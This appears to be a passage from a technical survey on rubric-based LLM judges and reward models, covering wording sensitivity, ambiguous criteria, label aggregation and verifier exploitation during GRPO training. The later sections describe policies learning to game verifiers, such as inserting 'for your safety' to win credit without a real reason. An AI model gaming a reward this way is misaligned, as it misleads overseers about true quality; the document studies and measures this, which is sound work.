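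Accuracy dropped across models of every type and size, in some cases to below chance. In the benchmark's math problems, correct solutions always put the final answer in a box and wrong ones put it under a heading. One change swapped the two formats, which lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. That model had partly relied on the box to identify correct solutions, a shortcut that is easy to learn when the format is fixed.

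Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to give similar scores to a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$. With $s$ as the human score, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r_\theta(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r_\theta(x, y) - r_\theta(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

The second term penalizes any difference between the two scores, with strength $\alpha$ (10 in most experiments). A comparison method adds the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same human scores. The table shows accuracy on the original and the altered benchmark.

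| Part of RewardBench | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy in the two chat categories and gave the best accuracy on altered text in every category except safety. It also lowered accuracy on the original benchmark by two to six points. Surprisingly, it did little to protect against paraphrasing in two of the four categories. On Chat Hard, paraphrasing lowered the standard model's accuracy by 6.6 points and the penalized model's by 6.4, and on reasoning the penalized model did slightly worse than the standard one. Most of the benefit came from better resistance to other changes,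 such as added quotation marks or distracting text.

The more robust model was also more useful for choosing responses. Wu and colleagues had a policy write 64 responses per prompt and kept the one each reward model scored highest. A prompted Llama 3 70B judge preferred the penalized model's pick to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases.

### What developers can do about it

The same penalty could train a criterion-conditioned model to give matching scores for a criterion $c$ and a paraphrase $\tilde{c}$. Using it alone would be risky because the easiest way to make the second term zero is to ignore the criterion. The training data would also need pairs in which a small change of wording reverses the correct verdict. Varying the template is a simpler precaution, and R3's training data already includes rubric templates with different phrasings. R3's published gains are in accuracy, so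 they don't show whether this variety made its verdicts more stable.

Once a judge is trained, developers can average its verdicts over several wordings. Repeating the same wording reduces noise but not a bias that the wording causes. Xu and colleagues measured how much averaging over different orders of the score descriptions improved agreement with human ratings. Ten runs in a fixed order achieved 8% of the improvement that came from ten balanced orders, while three different orders achieved 70% and five achieved 87%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference.

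Using ten balanced orders improved the correlation with human ratings modestly, by at most 0.08 compared with ten runs in a fixed order, with clear gains in 8 of 12 comparisons. Kim and colleagues got a similar result by averaging scores from a normal and a reversed scale, which raised the accuracy of four open-weight judges on RewardBench by about three points. Part of that gain may come from breaking ties, since averaging two whole-number scores can produce half points.

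It is less certain whether averaging works as well for reworded criteria, which Weng and colleagues leave to future work. The judges in their study tended to flip on different cases, which suggests that combining judges might also cancel some errors. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to combine the scores of ten prompted judges, and it held up better than a plain average when some scores were distorted. But they simulated the distortions by shifting scores rather than rewording prompts, and they used a language model playing different characters to generate the target preferences.

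Averaging over three wordings triples the computation needed for every verdict, a large increase for a training run that needs millions of them. Developers of a fine-tuned judge could instead average over wordings only once, when they label the training data. Reading a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer may also reduce the effect of wording, without extra computation. If a rewording moves the probability of "met" from 0.48 to 0.53, the generated verdict flips from 0 to 1, but a probability-based reward rises by only 0.05. This helps only with small shifts, and Wu and colleagues found that some changes altered rewards drastically even when the ranking of responses stayed the same.

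The easiest way to limit the effect of wording is to freeze the prompt. Under GRPO, all responses in a group should get the same wording in any case, or a difference caused by the prompt would look like a difference in quality. Publishing the exact prompt, model version and settings also lets others repeat the evaluation. Freezing the prompt makes the bias of its wording constant but doesn't remove it, so developers should compare the verdicts from a few candidate wordings with human labels before choosing one.

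Test reports should give a judge's stability as well as its accuracy, because either can be high without the other. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that lists a judge's excess flip rate, its response to strict and lenient criteria, its share of flips on clear cases and the test settings. For a criterion-conditioned reward model, it would be useful to add how much its verdicts vary between identical runs and how well they agree with human verdicts under each wording. Developers should measure these on their own criteria and in the system where the judge will run, since both the policy and the surrounding program changed the results in these studies.

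## What goes wrong when a criterion is ambiguous?

When a criterion has more than one reasonable reading, a judge may settle on one and give the same verdict under every wording, but still be wrong about what the criterion's author meant. Suppose the criterion is "gives appropriate advice about the drug interaction", and the reply warns a patient on a blood thinner that ibuprofen can cause bleeding and tells them to talk to a doctor first. Two clinicians who read the criterion carefully could still disagree. One might pass the reply because a doctor can weigh the risk, while the other might fail it because the patient should be told plainly not to take ibuprofen. Weng and colleagues treated flipped verdicts as more excusable when a criterion was ambiguous than when it was clear.

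### Five kinds of ambiguity

| Kind | Example | What readers can disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Vague word | "Gives appropriate advice" | Whether "talk to your doctor" is enough |
| Unstated threshold | "Keeps the answer brief" | Whether 120 words is brief |
| Unclear scope | "Cites a source for medical claims" | Whether one source will do, or every claim needs its own |
| Compound criterion | "Advises contacting a clinician and says why" | Whether the advice alone earns any credit |
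| Conflicting criteria, no stated priority | "Explains the risk fully" and "answers in one sentence" | Which reply is better when each meets one of them |

Vagueness and ambiguity are different problems. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give "harmful" as an example of an ambiguous word, because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" is vague, because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* defines the terms slightly differently, using "ambiguous" for instructions that lack context and "vague" for poorly defined concepts. The distinction matters because an author can fix an ambiguous word by naming the intended sense, while a vague word needs a boundary or some examples.

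Compound criteria are often clear about what they demand, but they leave open whether the author wanted half a success to count for nothing.

Conflicts between criteria matter more when a judge reads the whole rubric and picks the better of two responses than when a formula adds up weighted points, because the weights set the priority. Conflicts also matter more when they occur within a single criterion, such as one that requires a "thorough and concise" answer.

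### How the RIFT taxonomy divides the problem

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight failure modes in rubrics. Three experts criticized rubrics from five sources, GPT-5.2 proposed categories based on their comments, and the experts revised the categories over four rounds, covering 85 rubrics in all.

| RIFT failure mode | Meaning | Kind of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Evaluative words with nothing objective to anchor them | Vague words, some unstated thresholds |
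| Ungrounded | A checkable claim with no reference answer, source or procedure | Some unstated thresholds and unclear scope |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one item, with no partial credit | Compound criteria |
| Misaligned or rigid | The wrong goal, or needlessly strict demands | None |
| Missing criteria | A requirement of the task that no criterion covers | None |
| Hackable | A poor response can easily get top marks | None directly |
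| Low signal | Good and bad responses get similar scores | None directly |
| Redundant | Two criteria reward the same thing | None |

The last five modes can affect criteria that everyone reads the same way. For example, one of the taxonomy's rigid criteria calls for at least five academic citations in a haiku about winter, which is absurd but clear. The list has no mode for conflicting criteria, although the annotation rules refer to a "Self-Contradictory" label that no longer exists. A later version with nine modes adds "miscalibrated weighting", for rubrics in which minor requirements can outweigh the main one. This is closer but still doesn't cover criteria that conflict.

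The experts found subjective wording in 52.6% of human-written rubrics and 86.7% of synthetic ones, and non-atomic criteria in 26.3% and 60.0%, respectively. Human-written rubrics were more often misaligned or rigid (63.2%, compared with 20.0%). These percentages are rough because they appear to come from only 19 human-written and 30 synthetic rubrics. For synthetic rubrics, Qi and colleagues also found a weak correlation (0.16) between the number of faults and how often a judge disagreed with human preferences.

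Models agree poorly about which criteria are faulty. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied RIFT to HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Each of five prompted models flagged between 11.4% and 29.6% of the criteria as non-atomic. Pairs of models agreed little on any given failure mode, with an average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. The same models agreed closely, at 0.74 to 0.88, when they judged whether responses met the criteria. Two judges can therefore give the same verdict on a criterion that another model or a person would call badly written.

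### Why a single tick hides the problem

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* uses "indeterminacy" for cases where an instruction has no single correct response. For judges, the relevant kind is rating indeterminacy, where more than one verdict is correct under different reasonable readings of the criterion. Most labeling projects use forced choice, which requires each rater to pick exactly one answer, so the dataset doesn't record when a rater would have accepted either verdict.

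Suppose ten raters judge whether the ibuprofen reply "gives appropriate advice". Three accept only "met", one accepts only "not met", and six accept both. Of those six, five tick "not met", perhaps because they were taught to fail a response when in doubt.

| Raters | Verdicts they accept | Tick "met" | Tick "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Only "met" | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | Only "not met" | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Both | 1 | 5 |
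| Total | 9 accept "met", 7 accept "not met" | 4 | 6 |

The majority label is "not met" by 6 to 4, although more raters accept "met". If $q$ is the chance that a rater who accepts both will tick "met", the expected share of "met" ticks is

$$P(\text{tick "met"}) = 0.3 + 0.6\,q.$$

Here $q$ is 1/6, which gives a share of 0.4. If the same six people had a different habit, the share could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, so the majority can change even if nobody changes their view of the reply.

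It is impossible to tell from the ticks alone which answers each rater would accept. The vote would also be 6 to 4 if six raters accepted only "not met" and four accepted only "met". Those raters would really disagree, whereas most raters in the example would accept either answer.

### What training on these labels does

Let $p$ be the probability that a model in training gives to "met". With the majority label, the usual loss is $-\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0$. Training on all ten ticks instead gives

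$$-0.4\log p - 0.6\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.4$. The second target preserves the split vote, but it is still far below the 0.9 of raters who find "met" acceptable.

One example has little effect on a large model, but if annotators settle many similar cases the same way, the model can learn that "appropriate" requires a plain warning against the drug. It then gives new replies without that warning a probability near 0 of meeting the criterion. Using the probability instead of a generated verdict doesn't help, because the model has learned to give extreme probabilities in these cases. If this criterion replaces the clinician criterion in the ibuprofen rubric, with the same weight of 2, the reply scores 4/6 instead of 6/6. The policy then learns to satisfy a reading that the rubric's author may never have intended.

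When annotators interpret an ambiguous criterion differently from case to case, the model trained on their labels may end up uncertain. Filtering the training data can remove even that uncertainty. RLBFF, for example, dropped principles that were only partly fulfilled.

The evidence for this chain is uneven:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| People often give different ratings to the same item | Measured |
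| Forced choice hides which other verdicts a rater accepts | Follows from the format |
| Majority labels push probabilities toward 0 or 1 | Follows from the loss |
| Models differ in which verdict they pick when they accept several | Measured in prompted models |
| A fine-tuned judge applies one reading to new cases with too much confidence | Inferred |
| The policy adopts that reading | Inferred |

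Researchers could test the two inferred steps by training two copies of the same backbone, one on majority labels and the other on every verdict each rater accepts, and comparing their confidence on new ambiguous cases.

### Choosing the wrong judge

The same loss of information can mislead a developer choosing between judges. Suppose judge A accepts only "not met", while judge B accepts both verdicts but chooses "met" when forced to pick one. Measured against the majority label in the ten-rater example, A is marked correct and B wrong.

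In a multi-label comparison, each verdict instead gets its own score for how acceptable it is. The raters' scores are 0.9 for "met" and 0.7 for "not met", A's are 0 and 1, and B's are 1 and 1. The sum of squared differences from the raters' scores is 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B, so B is much closer to the raters by this measure.

Researchers used 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as fluency, factual consistency and toxicity, to test how often this kind of reversal matters. They asked eight commercial models, acting as judges, for a single answer and, separately, for every answer each model considered reasonable. The human datasets contained only single answers, so the researchers simulated the full sets of acceptable answers with a parameter $\beta$, the chance that a rater who ticked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. In the ten-rater example, with "met"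 as the positive option, $\beta$ is 5/6.

Judges differed widely in how they chose one answer when several were acceptable. For the fluency of summaries, their estimated $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. The best judge by each measure of agreement was then tested on two practical tasks: filtering content and estimating how many outputs have some property.

Judges selected with standard forced-choice measures did up to 31% worse than those selected with multi-label ratings. In one fluency test, using a forced-choice measure led to the selection of GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points. The multi-label measure did best at every simulated level of $\beta$, though measures that compare the whole distribution of ticks did nearly as well when $\beta$ was below about 0.2 to 0.3.

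Developers can relabel just a sample of their data. With 100 items rated both by forced choice and by marking every acceptable verdict, the researchers could estimate how the two kinds of rating relate, and the judges they selected were almost as good as those selected with full relabeling. The main weakness is that the human ratings were simulated. The results show that forced choice can favor the wrong judge, but not how often real raters would accept two verdicts on a typical rubric.

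### When pooled labels flatter the judge

Combining several people's ratings into one label can also make a judge look as good as a human. If three people rate a text 1, 3 and 5, the median is 3. A judge that answers 3 matches the label, while two of the people miss it by two points. The judge may have rated the text more accurately than they did, or it may just favor the middle of the scale.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined this effect on three software benchmarks in which people had rated code summaries, commit messages (short descriptions of a change to a program) and code readability. Raters disagreed on more than a third of the items on every criterion. For commit messages, six people's ratings differed by at least two points on a 0–4 scale in 45–50% of cases.

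To make the comparison fairer, the researchers scored each human rater against the median of the others. The best prompted judges from the original studies all scored below this human baseline overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better than those judges.

On the most disputed items, some judges seemed to outperform people, partly because of how the items were selected. Items chosen because certain raters disagreed on them will necessarily show low agreement among those raters, whereas the judge's ratings played no part in the selection. When He and colleagues put a held-out human in the judge's place, that person showed the same apparent advantage on disputed code summaries. A high score against pooled labels therefore doesn't show that a judge resolves ambiguous criteria better than people do.

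### Judges that read the same criterion differently

Agreement among models also varies with the criterion. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) prompted six models to judge responses, yes or no, on six criteria: refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses, some to questions about regulated fields such as finance or about automated decisions, and the rest to requests involving violence and similar harms. The study had no human labels, so its results measure consistency, not accuracy.

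The judges agreed more on the safety of the responses to violent requests than on the safety of the other group of responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the other group unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges passed most of them. This looks more like a disagreement about what "safe" means than a failure to notice something in the text.

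The researchers also translated the responses into five languages and checked whether each judge kept its verdict. Cultural sensitivity was the least reliable criterion. Among the criteria for regulated fields and automated decisions, explanation and warnings were the most reliable, and a judge can check both by looking for particular words in the response.

Raw agreement was misleading here. Llama 3.3 70B gave matching verdicts on cultural sensitivity across languages 96.2% of the time for that group, but a judge that answered "yes" at random 98% of the time would match itself about as often. The model's Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, was only 0.09. Alpha can mislead too, because a few changed verdicts can lower it sharply when nearly every answer is the same. Translation errors may also explain some of the changes, so these figures don't directly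 measure ambiguity.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry more about models that quietly settle such questions of interpretation. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model gives a single answer about a term that has several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the ways people normally discuss and contest its meaning. In 2023, for instance, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to help identify library books that depicted "sex acts" under a new state law, instead of having people review each book.

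People and institutions often settle disputed terms too, but courts and professional bodies usually do so through known procedures, with named authors and a chance to appeal. A model applies its interpretation to far more cases and often presents the result as final. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful. Their argument is conceptual, supported by examples rather than measurements. The argument applies fairly strongly to reward models, because the policy learns from verdicts that users never see.

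### Naming a winner that the rubric doesn't determine

Conflicting criteria allow a more exact test, because one can prove that the rubric doesn't determine which response wins. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to get to campus. Response A describes two options and what they cost. Response B recommends one option in a few words.

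| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Winner | | | A, 0.70 to 0.30 | B, 0.70 to 0.30 |

Let $x$ be the list of differences between A's and B's scores, and $\mathcal{W}$ the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The possible overall differences range from

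$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} w \cdot x \quad \text{to} \quad \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} w \cdot x.$$

A wins under the rubric only if the whole range is above zero, and B only if the whole range is below zero. In the campus example, the range is -0.4 to 0.4, so neither wins. A judge that names a winner anyway has added a priority that isn't in the rubric. If the judge doesn't declare that priority, Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion.

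The TradeoffBench benchmark contains 4,200 pairs of responses to simple tasks, each with five yes-or-no criteria that a program can check. In 1,345 pairs, each response is better on at least one criterion. In the main test, the judge didn't have to read the responses because the prompt listed which one won each criterion. Its instructions were to answer "UNDERDETERMINED" if the criteria conflicted, and not to use weights, priorities or majority votes.

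Six prompted open-weight models, running without extended reasoning, made no mistakes when two responses were equal or when one was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. When each response was better on some criteria, the models still picked a winner in some cases, 8.9% for Mistral Small 24B and 81.1% for GLM-4-9B. Some of these choices depended only on which response came first, but 577 stayed with the same response when the researchers swapped the order. All 577 favored the response that won more criteria, even though the prompt had banned deciding by majority.

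Models with reasoning turned on almost never broke the rule, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgements on a related test. So the failure on bare lists comes mostly from not following an explicit rule, and reasoning fixes it. Real responses are harder to judge. When GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, read the texts itself under a rubric with no stated trade-offs, in 29.8% of 400 verified conflicts it did not declare the priority it had used.

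Pan and colleagues also tested judges on pairs from MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, where four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. Despite an explicit rule against choosing, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 cases and one open-weight model did so in 25 of 29. But each judge had to score the criteria first, and if it scored them differently from the raters, its scores may not have conflicted.

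Differences in how people score each criterion may be a larger problem than how those scores are combined. MultiPref used each human rater's own scores to pick a winner, which had to be at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This winner contradicted the same rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When the average of other human raters' scores was used instead, the figure rose to 28.8%. Even a perfect rule for combining scores can't correct for people judging the individual criteria differently.

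### Rewriting and splitting

The most direct remedy is to write a better criterion. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as part of a measuring instrument, so changing its text changes what the judge measures. Its example of a bad rubric requires a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. With this rubric, a judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30.

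One method for revising an ambiguous criterion collects cases that a judge got wrong and has a model propose edits to the criterion. An edit can state when the criterion applies, replace an abstract word with something observable, add an example of a false positive, cap the score when a key element is missing, or split the criterion. The method accepts an edit only if it makes a judge using the criterion harder to fool and agreement between judges doesn't fall too far.

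These edits partly fixed the problem. The share of adversarial responses that scored high while violating the criterion's intent fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, though another model labeled which responses violated the intent. Agreement between prompted judges dropped slightly, from an alpha of 0.531 to 0.519. The edits also lengthen the criterion, to as much as 150 words. Roy and colleagues stress that agreement does not show that judgments are valid, because judges can share the same flawed reading.

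Splitting a criterion is simpler, but it can change what the criterion rewards. Suppose a criterion worth six points asks for "at least one of" three warning signs. A reply that names one sign gets all six points. Dixit and Hosseini replaced such criteria with separate ones of equal weight, which would give the same reply two points. If the criterion instead asks for "all of" the three signs, a reply that names two gets zero points before splitting and four after.

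Regrading the same responses after splitting compound criteria into separate criteria produced the expected pattern. On the affected conversations in HealthBench Professional, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by about 19. The effect reverses for criteria that subtract points, and splitting mostly raised scores on a mental-health benchmark with many such penalties. The ranking of the answering models stayed the same on both benchmarks.

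That is reassuring for comparing models but less so for training, because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, not the averages of different models. Splitting a criterion can also make the rubric worse, since a physician who wrote "at least one of" may have meant exactly that. Splitting the original clinician criterion's two points evenly raises the half-finished reply's score from 4/6 to 5/6, and the developer has to decide whether advice without a reason deserves that partial credit.

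### Examples and priorities

Some words are hard to rewrite more precisely, and examples near the boundary between passing and failing may then work better than a longer definition. For "appropriate advice", the author could add that "talk to your doctor before you take it" passes and "ask a doctor if you're worried" fails. RIFT doesn't count a criterion as subjective if it explains its evaluative words in this way. There is less evidence that examples improve verdicts, and LMUnit got mixed results even with descriptions of each score level.

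Clarifying an ambiguous criterion with examples takes expert time, and the experts first have to agree on the answers. A judge may also rely on a superficial feature of the examples, such as the phrase "talk to your doctor". Two contrasting examples that share most of their words make this less likely. For a fine-tuned model, such pairs should appear in the training data too, because examples in the prompt may not override an interpretation of the criterion that the model has already learned.

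When criteria conflict, their author can state a priority, such as "accuracy counts at least twice as much as brevity." This rules out many weightings, which settles some comparisons without a full set of weights. Pan and colleagues tested partial priorities on HUMAINE, a dataset of human ratings. Using these priorities settled 2.5 percentage points more comparisons than the strict rule, which names a winner only if it is at least as good on every criterion. In the newly settled cases, the result contradicted the human preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% under the strict rule. Stating a priority also lets users see whose values the judge is applying and object to them.

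### Multi-label targets and abstention

Sometimes the raters' disagreement is worth keeping. Instead of one probability, a judge can learn two, one for how acceptable "met" is and one for "not met". They need not add up to 1. With $a_v$ as the share of raters who accept verdict $v$ and $p_v$ as the model's estimate, a suitable loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{v} \big[a_v \log p_v + (1-a_v)\log(1-p_v)\big].$$

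In the ten-rater case, the targets are 0.9 for "met" being acceptable and 0.7 for "not met" being acceptable, and the developer must still turn them into a reward. A lenient rule gives credit whenever "met" is acceptable, so the criterion earns 0.9 of its weight. A strict rule gives credit only when "not met" is unacceptable, so the criterion earns 0.3. A developer who uses majority labels makes the same choice implicitly.

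Raters have to consider every answer, which takes more effort and may raise the cost of each label. The approach looks promising in the experiments on choosing judges, but those didn't involve training a reward model with it. Labeling a small sample both ways is a sensible first step, since it shows which criteria have the problem.

A judge can also abstain when the rubric doesn't settle the matter. The reasoning models on TradeoffBench show that judges can do this reliably when the inputs are clean. Abstaining works well in evaluation, where a person can review the unresolved cases. In training, however, every response must have a numerical score. Counting an abstention as "not met" has the same effect as adopting the strict reading. If the formula drops the criterion for that response alone, the ibuprofen reply gets 4/4, the same score as a reply that meets every criterion. The policy could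 then learn to write replies that make the judge abstain. Dropping the criterion for the whole group avoids this, but the policy then learns nothing from the criterion on that prompt.

### The case for leaving some criteria vague

Rubric writers sometimes choose a vague word on purpose because they can't list every case in advance. For example, "advises contacting a doctor within 24 hours" is easier to check than "conveys appropriate urgency", but a reply that tells a patient who is vomiting blood to call an ambulance at once would fail it. A sensible reader using the vague criterion would correctly pass that reply.

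Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin that even traffic law can benefit from some uncertainty. Streets with fewer signs and markings can have lower speeds and fewer accidents because drivers pay attention to the people around them instead of relying on the rules. Developers likewise train models on constitution-style documents with deliberately open principles. In RIFT, the human-written rubrics had less subjective wording than the synthetic ones but were about three times as likely to be misaligned or rigid, which fits the concern about precision. Precise criteria can also be easier for a policy to satisfy to the letter.

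The argument for vague criteria depends on who applies them. A driver or a physician can notice an unusual case, ask what the rule is for, and be held accountable for the decision. A frozen reward model applies whatever reading it learned, perhaps millions of times, and nobody reviews most of its verdicts. Vagueness is easiest to defend when experts can't state the rule but still reach the same verdict on real responses, because the model can then learn a consistent standard from their labels. A developer can check this by asking a few experts to mark every verdict they would accept for each response in a sample. If the experts nearly always accept only one verdict, and agree on which one, the vague wording is adequate. If they often accept both verdicts, someone should choose a reading before training starts, because otherwise the model will learn whichever reading the annotators happen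 to use.

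## What happens when another model is trained to satisfy the criteria?

A fixed test measures a verifier on existing responses. During training, the policy keeps writing new responses and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward, including anything the verifier wrongly accepts. An error that is rare on the test can therefore become common as training continues.

Suppose a verifier checks replies about ibuprofen against the criterion "advises contacting a clinician and says why". Among replies that give no reason, it passes 80% of those containing the phrase "for your safety", which it misclassifies as a reason, and 3% of the rest. If 2% of the replies without a reason contain the phrase, the verifier passes 4.5% of all such replies. Each one that passes earns the same credit as a complete reply, so training makes the phrase more common. Once the phrase appears in 90% of the replies without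 a reason, the verifier passes 72% of them, although its weights haven't changed.

Errors on the best-scoring responses matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show this with the standard training objective, which maximizes the reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The ideal policy under that objective is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

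If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a response with a reward of 1 relative to one with a reward of 0.5 by 148. Errors near the bottom of the reward scale hardly matter because the policy stops generating responses that score that low.

Their formula gives the average quality of responses after training, where quality is a response's percentile among the original model's responses, so the average starts at 0.50. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training on a correct reward raises the average to 0.90. The average still reaches 0.90 if the reward ranks the worse half of the responses in reverse order, but only 0.60 if it reverses the better half. The derivation assumes that training finds the ideal policy, which real training only approximates.

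Accuracy on a fixed test can be misleading for other reasons too. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, training against the probe that agreed best with GPT-4o produced the worst policy.

### Measuring exploitation during training

Mahmoud and colleagues followed this process through whole training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using a prompted judge as the verifier (GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same responses against the same rubrics but did not influence the training.

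The two verifiers looked fairly similar on fixed responses. Measured against medical experts' verdicts, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2. The panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9.

To see what happened in training, the researchers tested the policy on the same 300 prompts every 25 steps. A criterion counts as newly credited if the verifier passes the policy's current response on it but failed the response from the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

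$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k^{(t)} J_k^{(t)}}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k^{(t)}}.$$

Here $N_k^{(t)}$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited at checkpoint $t$, and $J_k^{(t)}$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the verifier newly credits a reply about ibuprofen for mentioning the bleeding risk (weight 3) and for explaining its advice (weight 2), and the panel rejects only the second. The exploitation rate is then 2/(3 + 2), or 40%.

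| Questions | GPT-4o-mini as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rises from 39% to 65% | Stays between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rises from 63% to 75% | Stays between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of what the policy newly got credit for was wrong in the panel's view. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points.

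The rate can also rise because real improvements run out, leaving errors as a larger share of the new credits. But the policy did get worse after step 200. Its HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 out of 100 by that step, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports a quarter). The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 and finished at 31.6.

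So two verifiers that scored four points apart on a fixed test led to a large difference in training. The evidence has two main weaknesses. The panel also consists of models, which may share some of the verifiers' mistakes, and each setting had only one training run.

### What the verifiers wrongly accepted

GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The ibuprofen examples are invented.

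| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Reply that the verifier wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Advises contacting a clinician and says why" | "Talk to your doctor before you take it." |
| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | "States that the combination raises bleeding risk" | "Avoid ibuprofen while you are on a blood thinner." |
| Accepts a loose topical match | 29.4% | "States that the combination raises bleeding risk" | "Ibuprofen can interact with blood thinners." |

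In the second example, a knowledgeable reader can infer that the danger is bleeding, but the patient may not. The types overlap. The taxonomy lists a missing reason under implied content, so the unexplained advice in the first row could also belong there.

The verifiers' prompt instructed them to pass a criterion only if the response met every part of it, but that clearly wasn't enough. Splitting compound criteria would make it harder for a verifier to pass a partly met criterion, but it wouldn't stop the verifier from inferring content or accepting a related claim.

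GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both verifiers and hardly changed during training. Training seems to have produced more errors from the same few weaknesses. A developer could therefore look for these weaknesses before training by writing replies that are incomplete or merely on topic and checking whether the verifier passes them.

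### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate takes three calls to frontier models for every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which doesn't use a judge. It measures how far the policy's ordinary responses are from those it would write if it could read the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric $C$ in the policy's prompt and sampled ten responses per question. They then calculated the average log-probability per token that the same policy gives to each response, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it:

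$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big].$$

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the responses with the rubric available. If the typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is about -0.22. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the reward based on the panel's verdicts, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the gap stopped closing midway through training, around when the panel's reward peaked. The verifier's own reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so someone watching only that reward would have had no reason to stop training midway.

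The method works only if the policy writes good responses when it has the rubric, as it did here. With the medical rubrics in its prompt, even the untrained model received 0.75 from the panel, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never got above 0.38 without them. The signal probably can't detect a flaw in the rubric, because the target responses are written to satisfy that same rubric.

### When the rubric leaves something out

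A verifier can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse responses if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model. The frontier judges preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they were not.

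The judges' ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | -0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | -2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | -1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | -0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | -1.02 |
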